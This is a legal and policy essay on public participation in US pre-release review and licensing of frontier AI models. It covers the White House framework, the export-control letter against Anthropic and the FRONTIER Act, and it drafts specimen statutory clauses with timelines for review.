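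The order contains nothing about public notice, comment or hearings. Section 3(c) says it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and section 5(c) says it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Suppose a university security researcher finds a way to make a released model write working attack code and suspects that its successor has the same flaw. She can write to an official, but she cannot find out whether the government is reviewing the successor, and no one is required to reply.

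The companies under review had more influence. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in early August but would not release it publicly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". A second Axios *Scoop*, from September 2026, reported that companies had seen a draft and sent back proposed changes. This resembled notice and comment, except that only selected companies could take part.

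Protect Democracy Project, the nonprofit that made the September agreement, is suing to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the White House's cyber office told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. According to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), these include a seven-page document from July 31 called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal communications. The privilege claim looks weak if this is the text that officials discussed with the companies four days later.

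There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since the results could show attackers what a model can do. Those reasons are much weaker for the basic rules of the review, such as who takes part and how long it lasts. The public may also see less of the results than before. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing center to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order.

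### Has the review become a license?

Conner argues in an earlier Center for American Progress article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the administration now licenses AI models in practice. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. Conner thinks OpenAI cooperated partly because it saw the government act against Anthropic two weeks before the limited release. The White House disputes that this is licensing. An official told CNBC that it doesn't provide approvals for companies' AI releases, according to a repost of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

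Conner's account fits the events better, but the official's answer matters legally. If OpenAI needed permission, its clearance was arguably a license under the APA's broad definition, and outsiders had the Act's few default protections. If the company was free to ignore the request, there was no license, and an outsider would struggle to identify any decision to challenge. Under either view, the public would have had no right to comment on GPT-5.6. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticizes the order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

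### Why export control law gives the public even less

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a binding order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Users regained access on July 1.

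The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export and takes effect immediately. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it doesn't publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg published the text four days later. Rozenshtein describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

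David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The security researcher might have had useful evidence on this technical question, but Commerce had no duty to ask for it.

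Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which removes most of the protections that outsiders have when an agency issues an ordinary license. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under that Act from most of the APA, including sections 553 to 559 and the chapter on court review. This has several consequences:

- Commerce does not have to take comments under section 553, even on a general rule.
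- An outsider can't rely on section 555 for a chance to appear or for a brief explanation when Commerce turns down a request.
- Nobody can use the APA to ask a court whether the decision was arbitrary.

Section 4820 also generally requires Commerce to keep license applications and related information confidential, unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. If Anthropic had applied for a license to serve customers abroad, the researcher probably could not have read the application. The chemist in the earlier solvent example could at least ask for a reason and, with standing, sue.

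The letter cites Section 4817 of the export statute, which requires a public comment period in the process for identifying emerging technologies that need controls. That gives people a say on a category of technology, but not on one company's license. A challenger could still ask whether Commerce had put models like Fable through that process before it sent the letter.

Courts can also hear claims that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the main statutory dispute, which is whether letting foreigners use Fable online counts as a "release" of technology under export rules. Users never see the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models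 on its answers. The essay finds that argument weak because Commerce has previously said that potential access alone is not a release. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* also considers it unsettled how export controls apply to models that stay on American servers.

These lawsuits are hard to win without the APA. In *NRC v. Texas*, the Supreme Court compared a claim that an agency had exceeded its powers to a "Hail Mary pass". Even a victory would only limit what Commerce can do under export law, and wouldn't give the public a role in deciding whether a model is safe.

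The best argument for the letter's procedure is speed. If the flaw was as serious as Sacks said, a 30-day comment period would have left it open to attackers for a month. But the need for speed can't justify Commerce's silence afterward. In the letter, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries but didn't explain which of those uses the models made possible. It could have explained its concern in general terms once Anthropic had withdrawn the models.

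### The FRONTIER Act

The most relevant bill is H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like the nuclear hearing bills, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, if Congress doesn't pass it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, but no developer would need approval for a particular model. The bill would create a license for independent verification organizations, the private auditors that would assess the largest developers at least every six months. Expert panels would advise the department on those licenses, and the bill gives the public no role in them.

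The bill's only provision for public comment is section 3(a), which requires "each regulation" to follow section 553 of the APA. People could therefore comment on the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and on the rules for auditors. For individual models, the bill relies on publication and gives the public no chance to comment on whether a developer's model meets those minimum requirements.

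| Event | What the public could read | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a new model | The developer's report, with its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | Contact the developer through a channel that the report must describe |
| An auditor assesses one of the largest developers | A summary and a redacted copy, within 30 days after the developer receives the assessment | No specific right; only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could dispute a redaction |
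| A serious safety incident occurs | No required public report | Send Commerce a confidential report |
| Commerce suspends or restricts a dangerous model | The final order, with redactions, but not the provisional order that comes first | No specific right |

A developer must publish the first report "before, or concurrently with" the model's release, so the researcher might not see the risk assessment until release day. She could send her evidence to the developer, but the bill doesn't require a reply. Commerce officials "shall review" a developer's report of a serious incident but only "may review" one from her. She couldn't get the auditor's full assessment through a records request, because section 5(r) exempts it from the Freedom of Information Act.

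The bill does provide for a hearing in section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary has the burden of proof. No outsider has a right to take part, even one whose discovery prompted the order. A developer may also ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days but need not hear from anyone else.

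It makes sense to give the developer the strongest procedural rights, because the order can shut down its business. But an outsider's interest is greatest when the Secretary declines to act or lifts an order early, and the bill provides no way to petition in either situation. Unlike the export statute, though, the bill has no general exemption from the APA, so the researcher could probably claim a brief explanation under section 555(e) if Commerce refused her written request to suspend a model.

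The bill would also restrict the use of secret letters. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary would have to publish every final order. That requirement would apply only to restrictions based on that risk, so Commerce could cite a less extreme danger to national security and try to use export controls again.

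### State laws and published safety reports

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The section on audits also mentions requirements to obtain "approval" before releasing a model, so it would probably block a state licensing requirement aimed at catastrophic risks, along with any public hearing attached to it. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, requires states to let the public participate.

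SB 53 requires developers to publish some of their safety documents, but this disclosure does not by itself give readers a right to be heard. A researcher who found a mistake in a published report could tell a journalist, which might embarrass the company into correcting it. She would have a right to comment only if a law required an official to consider her objection before deciding something about the model.

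Critics of the current system have mostly asked for protections other than public comment. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set "meaningful standards and a defined process". Conner's list for Congress includes mandatory disclosure of restrictions on models, access to the courts and a possible congressional override, but not public comment on individual models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Rozenshtein quotes, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". These proposals mainly respond to the treatment of Anthropic, which raised fears that the government had restricted a model without good reason. Public comment would also help when officials and a developer agree to release a model but an outsider has evidence that they are wrong.

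## What would a frontier AI licensing statute need to say?

If Congress wants the public to have a role in each AI approval, it must write that role into the licensing law, because the APA won't provide one. A robust licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Lawmakers could add a public role to that bill. A draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

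Suppose Congress creates a licensing agency (the Agency) and lets it approve a frontier model only if the developer shows that the model is safe enough for its intended use. Nine clauses in the statute would determine whether anyone else can take part in that decision, including a security researcher who suspects that a new model has the same flaw as the last one.

### Which decisions the procedure covers

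> The Agency shall follow this Act's public procedures before it grants, renews or transfers a license for a covered model, approves a major update, or lifts a restriction. A major update is a change to a model or its release that could materially increase its dangerous abilities or weaken its safeguards. Releasing a model's weights is always a major update. A license lasts one year. Any person may petition the Agency to suspend a license, and the Agency shall answer with reasons within 30 days.

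The petition fills a gap in reactor law, which gives neighbors no hearing when the NRC declines to act against a running plant. Renewal lets users report what went wrong during the year, as WLBT's viewers did.

The definition of a major update is broader than the closest one in a bill, which is in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act. That text defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, that calls for a new risk assessment. Extra training that made a model more dangerous but left the service unchanged might not count under the bill.

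Definitions in this field go out of date quickly. LawAI calls the general problem "governance misspecification", in which a legal rule relies on a stand-in for what lawmakers care about and the stand-in stops matching it. Its examples include "frontier AI" and computing thresholds. The July FRONTIER Act let officials raise its computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so a dangerous model that needed less computing could fall outside the law. The Agency should be able to move the threshold in either direction after notice and comment.

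Defining a covered model by its abilities would avoid that problem but would require ways to define and measure those abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements and definitions that do not exist, including for loss of control. Congress would probably have to start with a computing threshold and let the Agency add models that show dangerous abilities in tests.

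Congress must also decide at what stage a developer needs a license. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) argues for licensing throughout a system's life cycle. A license that covers only release would let the developer use the model internally while the public comments on it.

### Who may take part

> Any person may comment on an application without showing a personal stake.

The NRC usually presumes that people within about 50 miles of a reactor have a stake in its licensing. Distance can't serve as a similar test for software used over the internet, so the Clean Air Act's "any person" rule suits an AI model better. Under that rule, the Agency can also go straight to the researcher's evidence without first arguing about how the model might hurt her.

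The same rule allows comments from competitors who want to delay a rival, foreign governments, and anyone with a program that writes comments. The Council on Environmental Quality could easily set aside the form letters about its NEPA rule, but a language model can word every letter differently. Fixed deadlines remove most of the incentive to send comments in bulk, because 10,000 comments then delay a decision no longer than ten do. The Agency would still need enough staff to find the useful ones.

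### What the public can read

> Within five days after accepting an application, the Agency shall publish a public version of the developer's safety case. It shall later publish a draft finding with its reasons, its own test results and any proposed conditions. The Agency may withhold only details that would reveal a trade secret or materially help someone cause serious harm, and shall describe what it withholds and why.

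A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reader can check each step of the argument, which is impossible with the short notice that pesticide law requires. The July FRONTIER Act would have let developers decide what to redact if they described and justified the redactions and gave Commerce the full text. The specimen clause leaves that decision to the Agency, because a developer has reasons to hide embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones.

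Safety evidence for AI is harder to publish than a flood calculation. Suppose testers made 5,000 attempts to get a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious, and its safeguards stopped 97% of them. The public version could include those figures, the testers' qualifications, and how long they worked, but not the 150 prompts that succeeded. Even from the percentage, an attacker could learn that repeated attempts might work. But without the prompts, the researcher can't tell whether the testers tried hard enough, which may be what she doubts.

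A further sentence would reduce that problem:

> At least three outside experts with no financial tie to the developer shall read the withheld material and publish their opinion on whether it supports the draft finding.

Commenters would have to trust experts they did not choose, but that is better than trusting only the developer and the officials who have already drafted an approval.

### When people comment

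> The Agency shall publish its draft finding within 30 days after accepting a complete application, take comments for the next 30 days, and decide within 14 days after that. It may not grant the license before comments close.

At the NRC's new public meetings and under the pesticide statute, the public comments before there is an analysis to check, and NEPA no longer guarantees a chance to comment on a draft. Under the specimen clause, the researcher could point to the paragraph where the Agency's testers missed the flaw she found, and she could do so before it was too late for officials to change the result.

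The clause adds 44 days to the Agency's review. A developer will object that a competitor could overtake its model in that time, and might also argue that the wait violates the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat limits on model release as an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They think a well-drafted approval law would probably survive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required short, definite time limits and prompt court review. A law that let the Agency keep asking for more comments would therefore be much easier to challenge in court than one with a fixed limit.

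Officials sometimes miss deadlines, as EPA often has with Clean Air Act petitions. If a missed deadline meant automatic approval, a developer could release a model that nobody had finished checking, perhaps only because an office was short of staff. A safer rule would let the developer ask a court to order a decision.

### Written comments, a meeting or a hearing

> During the comment period, the Agency shall accept written comments and hold an online public meeting at which its technical staff shall answer questions.

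This wording avoids the word "hearing", which the NRC now satisfies with a meeting and five-minute turns. If Congress wants more than that, it should use the phrase that triggers the APA's formal procedures:

> If a commenter shows a genuine dispute about a fact that matters to the license, the Agency shall decide that issue on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing.

Cross-examination would help with some disputes about models. For example, if a developer ran its safety tests on an earlier version than the one it plans to sell, its engineers would have to admit this under questioning. But many of the important disputes concern predictions, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well with millions of users. Experts can honestly disagree about such predictions, and questioning them is unlikely to settle the matter.

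Once a case is headed for a formal hearing, the APA also bars the developer from privately discussing the merits with the officials who will decide it. But testing a model can require daily conversations with the engineers who built it. The Agency could keep its testers out of the decision, but the deciding officials would then have less direct knowledge of the model.

### A duty to answer

> When it decides, the Agency shall answer every point that, if correct, would justify refusing the license or changing its conditions. One answer may cover many comments.

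The European Commission takes comments on genetically modified food but does not have to answer them. Under the Clean Air Act, the general duty to answer comments on an operating permit exists only in EPA's regulations, so EPA could repeal it. Putting the duty in the AI statute would prevent the licensing agency from repealing it.

The clause also defines which points count, so the Agency could ignore 5,000 comments that merely oppose AI. A large number of plausible technical claims written by software would be harder to ignore, and somebody would have to test each one. The Agency could reasonably ask commenters for steps to reproduce any problem they report.

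An answer can be dangerous in itself. If the researcher describes a way around the model's safeguards and the Agency publicly agrees that it works, every attacker has a confirmed method. So the clause needs an exception:

> A commenter may submit dangerous details in confidence. The Agency shall answer the commenter directly and publish a general description of the problem and the Agency's response.

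### Small updates and emergencies

> (a) The Agency may approve a minor update without first taking public comment if the developer certifies, with test results, that the update adds no dangerous ability and weakens no safeguard. The Agency shall publish the certificate within three days and assess the combined effect of all updates to a model in any 12-month period.
>
> (b) In an emergency, the Agency may approve, restrict or suspend a model immediately. It shall publish its reasons within seven days and then take public comment for 30 days. The decision lapses after 60 days unless the Agency confirms it.

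Developers change their models often, and requiring a month of comment on each correction would leave known flaws in place. In reactor law, the exception for amendments grew out of an irreversible release of radioactive gas. A release of model weights can't be reversed either once strangers have copied them, so the statute should never treat it as minor.

The time limits resemble those for emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act. A provisional order would have lasted at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not have issued another on the same facts. A final order would have lasted 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

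Exceptions tend to spread. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 Government Accountability Office survey that found agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. A developer could also split a major update into ten minor ones, so the clause adds them together.

Other critics would say that the exception is too narrow. *RTFB*, by the blogger Zvi, reviews a model law published in 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The model law required separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment, and new permits for substantial changes. Zvi worried about how many applications a company would have to file in the ordinary course of business, and noted that the wording on added "features" might cover even a new button. The model law also had a two-page fast-track form for specialized systems, such as those for weather forecasting. He thought eligibility for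 the fast track should depend on a system's underlying abilities rather than its stated purpose. The specimen clause follows that advice, but the Agency would need to publish examples before developers could rely on it.

### No waivers and no detours

> The Agency may add to these procedures by regulation but may not waive, shorten or replace them. No federal official may use another law, including the Export Control Reform Act, to withdraw a covered model from users in the United States because of its abilities, unless that law refers to this section. An order that a developer can obey only by withdrawing the model counts as withdrawing it.

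The first sentence would prevent the Agency from using a rule to shorten the time for challenges, as the NRC did for reactors in 2026. The rest responds to the letter that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Commerce relied partly on a power to set "interim controls" on emerging technology. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that officials are using enforcement, without public rulemaking, to work out how export controls apply to AI models.

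The specimen clause borrows wording from section 8(l) of the July FRONTIER Act, which would also have let developers sue over restrictions imposed by another route. The clause is not limited to imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter formally restricted only foreigners, but the clause would have applied to it because Anthropic couldn't reliably identify them.

National security officials would reasonably object that if a spy tells them a foreign army is using a model, even a general statement of reasons could expose the spy. The emergency clause lets the Agency act immediately and withhold dangerous details, but it still requires some public explanation and comment. Commerce could still block particular foreign customers under export law, as long as Americans kept their access. If Congress thinks that is not enough, it should add a narrow exception for intelligence sources to the statute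 instead of leaving all of export law available as an alternative.

The clause should also exempt license suspensions from the December 2026 permitting law, which may restrict an agency's power to revoke permits.

Congress would also have to decide whether to override state AI laws. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that a Senate draft from September would do so, while also creating a power to block unsafe models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called another draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework so far but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the newest bills overrides stronger state laws. If that remains so, a state could add its own hearings.

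### Court review for commenters

> Any person who commented has 30 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review a license. The court shall consider only issues that someone raised during the comment period or that nobody could have raised then. It may examine withheld evidence in private. The license stays in effect unless the court suspends it.

This clause follows the Clean Air Act, which lets commenters go to court, rather than the rule for nuclear licenses that defeated Texas.

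But the right to sue would help fewer people than it seems to. The Constitution lets federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury, and in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot waive this requirement for the public at large. Someone who lives beside a factory and breathes its smoke has such an injury. The researcher shares the risk of a cyberattack with everyone else, so a court might well dismiss her suit. A hospital attacked with the help of an earlier version of the model would have a better case. Most commenters would therefore benefit more from the duty to answer comments than from the right to sue.

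Developers will worry about years of uncertainty. For emergency orders, the July FRONTIER Act required the court to set a schedule within 10 days and gave the losing side 30 days to appeal. An AI licensing statute could copy both deadlines.

### A calendar for one model

Suppose a developer files a complete application on Monday, January 4, 2027, and the Agency accepts it the same day. The table shows when the developer could release the model to the public under six designs, if the Agency met every deadline and approved the application. The reactor rows use the NRC's new targets and assume that the hearing notice also appears on January 4.

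| Design | Days | Earliest public release |
|---|---|---|
| Government review only | 30 | February 3 |
| Review, 15 days of comment, 7 days to reply | 52 | February 25 |
| Review, 30 days of comment, 14 days to reply | 74 | March 19 |
| The same, with a hearing on one disputed issue in another 60 days | 134 | May 18 |
| Reactor hearing, Expedited track | 147 to 162 | May 31 to June 15 |
| Reactor hearing, Standard track | 262 | September 23 |

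In 2026, frontier models appeared much faster than most of these schedules would allow. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, according to Bullock, and launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9, according to Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026). The gap was 40 to 69 days, depending on the date of the April announcement. Seventeen days after Anthropic's launch, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed the limited release of GPT-5.6, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). These few releases, by two companies in one spring, give only a rough idea of the pace.

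A 30-day review fits within the time between Anthropic's model releases. It might not delay a public release at all, because the executive order places the government's 30 days before a limited release to trusted partners. The 52-day design falls within the range, the 74-day design is slightly too long, and every design with a hearing is far too long.

A review that lasts longer than the gap between releases delays each model, but it doesn't necessarily make releases less frequent, since the Agency can examine two models at once. If a company filed a new application every 40 to 69 days, a 262-day hearing would end with three to six newer models waiting behind the first. The parties would be arguing about a system its developer had long since surpassed, and customers might be left with an older model with weaker safeguards.

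A developer could lose fewer than 74 days by filing while it was still preparing the product for sale. But the public part alone takes 44 days, more than twice as long as either government delay in the summer of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* puts those delays at 19 days for Anthropic's shutdown and two weeks for GPT-5.6's restricted rollout. RANE reports that OpenAI accepted the restriction but publicly opposed making such government control over access "the long-term default".

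Congress could recover some of the time with a staged release. The Agency would let the developer serve a limited group of vetted customers from day 30, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, while the public commented on the broader release. The company would earn some revenue, and officials would learn how the model behaved in real use. But officials who have approved the first stage may find it awkward to refuse the second. In the dicamba case, a court raised a similar concern about an agency that takes comments after committing itself. Staging makes no sense for a release of model weights, since one customer could pass them to the whole world.

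### A minimal version and a full version

A legislator who wanted the shortest workable text could combine the essential clauses into one paragraph:

> The Agency shall publish a public version of the safety case when it accepts an application to license a covered model, renew a license, or make a major update. It shall then publish a draft finding with reasons, accept written comments from any person for at least 15 days, and answer every significant point when it decides. It may approve minor updates without comment. In an emergency, it may decide first and take comments within 30 days. The Agency may not waive this section by regulation, and no official may use another law to avoid it. Any person who commented may seek judicial review.

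This version matches the 52-day row if the Agency finishes its draft in 30 days and replies in seven. Fifteen days is very short for a technical comment, although EPA allows no more for some pesticides. Publishing the safety case early helps, because the researcher would have about six weeks to study it before comments closed.

The main loss is the chance to test evidence. The researcher could write that the developer had tested the wrong version, but nobody would have to answer her under oath or show her the test logs. The paragraph also leaves out the outside experts, the public meeting and the petition to suspend a license. Courts would have to decide what "significant" means, but they have been doing that for decades in cases about rules.

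The full version keeps that paragraph, lengthens the comment period to 30 days, and adds:

> (b) A commenter may request a hearing by identifying a specific dispute of fact that matters to the license and supporting it with evidence. The Agency shall rule on the request within 14 days after comments close.
>
> (c) If it grants the request, the Agency shall decide the dispute on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing, within 60 days. It may not license the model before then.
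>
> (d) The person who requested the hearing is a party. Her lawyer and one expert may see withheld evidence after a security check.
>
> (e) The Agency shall pay the reasonable costs of a party who could not otherwise afford to take part and whose evidence is likely to help it decide.

With these additions, the researcher could demand the logs and question the engineers who made them. The Agency would have to base its decision on evidence that both sides had seen. Payment of costs matters because few university researchers could afford a case as expensive as a reactor challenge.

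This version takes about two months longer whenever the Agency grants a hearing, and the 60-day limit may be optimistic. The July FRONTIER Act's hearing could have lasted 30 days even with no outsiders taking part. Security checks can take months, so the Agency would need a pool of experts it had already cleared. Every additional reader of the withheld evidence also makes a leak more likely. A rival company with a large legal budget could use the hearing more easily than the researcher could.

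For an ordinary release, the minimal version is the better choice, because the Agency can suspend the license if the researcher turns out to be right. The full version makes more sense for the release of weights, because nobody can undo it and finding a serious mistake beforehand is well worth a four-month delay. Congress could adopt the paragraph for all licenses and the hearing only for weights.

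### The case for neither

Some people who want strict control of AI would leave out both versions. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedures are too slow for the technology, and they want Congress to exempt an approval system from some of those procedures, including the APA. They count up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for comment, and up to 90 days for a second White House review. Together, these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting drafting. Clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers standard forms and questionnaires, can take up to 208 days.

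These figures are a good reason to simplify how the Agency writes its general standards, which could be obsolete before they took effect. They have little bearing on whether to allow comment on a single model, because none of these reviews applies to an individual license. Congress could drop the White House and paperwork reviews and still allow 15 days of comment on each application. A complete exemption from the APA would go much further and, as export law already does, remove even the brief explanation that a rejected outsider can now request.

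A better argument for confidential review is that experts with full access may find more problems than a thousand outsiders who see only a redacted summary. The experts can run the model, see the prompts that defeated its safeguards and discuss them frankly with the developer. Most current proposals rely on such experts. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organizations. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would base permits on independent private audits. According to Lawfare, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier have proposed a voluntary arrangement in which the Commerce Department's testing center would "kick the tires".

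But secrecy makes other problems worse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, predicts that AI licensing would let companies capture their regulator and let politicians punish firms they dislike. Cato objects to licensing itself, but anyone who shares its fears should worry more about private decisions than public ones. If the Agency published no findings, nobody outside it could tell if it approved one company's model and refused a similar one from a company that had criticized the president.

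In a confidential review, officials also tend to hear more from the applicant than from skeptics. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law, a panel of three would have decided on each application within 60 days, and a rejected company could appeal within the agency and then go to court. Zvi thought giving rejected companies this appeal was backward, since the law's main purpose was to prevent mistaken approvals. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments he published, liked the idea of a second official with standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough, but worried that confidentiality rules might hinder such challenges.

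A statute without public comment should give that official firmer powers:

> An independent public advocate shall have access to all evidence and may appeal any approval. Any person may send the advocate evidence about a model, and the advocate shall tell that person whether the Agency considered it.

The advocate would read the prompts that the researcher could never see and, at least inside the Agency, could contest an approval without proving a personal injury. This would add almost no delay and reveal almost nothing. But the advocate can't know what outsiders have discovered unless they write in, and they will write in time only if they know an application is pending. Even this version should therefore require the Agency to publish the name of each model under review and the deadline for each decision.
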